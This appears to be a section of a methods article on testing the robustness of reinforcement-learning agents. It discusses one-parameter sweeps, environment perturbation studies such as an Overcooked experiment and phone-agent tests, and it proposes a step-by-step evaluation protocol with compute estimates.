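A researcher who tests only one changed setting in effect helps choose which agent wins, because the ranking can differ at other settings. Reporting the scores at every setting, including the point where two agents' curves cross, avoids this. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues tested only one level of noise and suggest trying others to find where the agents' ranking changes.

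### Changes of another kind

A multiplier test covers only one kind of change. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, treats changes to the environment separately from disturbances to the agent's actions. An agent that copes with one kind may not cope with another.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found this in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks make and serve soup. They trained some agents with RADIAL, a method that protects against tiny changes in the numbers an agent observes. Then they randomly added up to three things to the kitchen before each game, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter.

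Across six kitchens, ordinary agents' scores fell by 74% to 96%, and RADIAL agents' scores fell by 49% to 87%. Agents that had trained with such additions lost 23% to 56%. An extra onion barely makes cooking soup harder, so most of these losses are probably due to brittleness. RADIAL's protection carried over only partly, and its agents also scored lower in the unchanged kitchens.

Similarly, an agent that handles stronger zombies may still fail on a new map or under a new rule, as the poor results on unfamiliar Plants vs. Zombies levels suggest. The only way to find out is to test those changes too.

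### Why single sweeps are still useful

Sweeping one parameter at a time takes little compute and is easy to repeat. If the difference in results is larger than chance would explain, the one parameter that changed must be the cause. Saltelli and colleagues give this as one reason modellers keep using such sweeps. Another is that a model is more likely to break down when many inputs change together. For example, a game with every difficulty parameter doubled might be impossible to play.

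Knowing why an agent fails can help researchers fix it. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate phones, with one disturbance per task, such as larger text, a pop-up or a tap that did nothing. When the layout changed, agents often kept tapping where a button used to be. After closing a pop-up, some lost track of the original task. The researchers added a step that checks for these problems before each action. In the one agent they tried it on, this reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them.

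Sweeping one parameter at a time is also the first step in finding interactions, because researchers need the separate effects to compare their sum with the effect of changing the parameters together. If the two are close at a few joint settings, a full grid is probably unnecessary.

### A test protocol

The following could be a reasonable test for an agent in a survival game with four parameters, such as enemy health, enemy damage, spawn rate and hunger.

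1. Choose the parameters, values and measures before seeing any results. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* took some of its changes from an earlier paper, to avoid picking ones that suited its own method.
2. Sweep each parameter over 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2 while the others stay at 1, so that the test includes easier settings, as the Atari tests did.
3. Test each pair of parameters at double their original values, then all four doubled. This adds seven joint settings to the 17 in the sweeps.
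4. Train reference agents at 0.5 and 2 for each parameter and at the joint settings. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), agents learned to keep a simulated robot upright when pushed. Doubling the force of the pushes lowered success from 50.3% to 17.8% even though the agents retrained with the stronger pushes, so a similar drop in a fixed agent would not be evidence of brittleness.
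5. Run a weak player and a strong one at every setting, for example a random agent and a script that can see the whole map, to check for floor effects and poorly trained reference agents.
6. Record success at each skill, survival time and causes of death as well as return.
7. Test at least ten trained agents and calculate intervals from their individual drops.

Testing each of the ten agents for 100 episodes at each of the 24 settings would take 24,000 episodes. Training five reference agents at each of 15 settings would take 75 runs, or about 40 hours at JAXtari's average speed. A researcher with less time could train reference agents only at the settings where the agent's score fell most.
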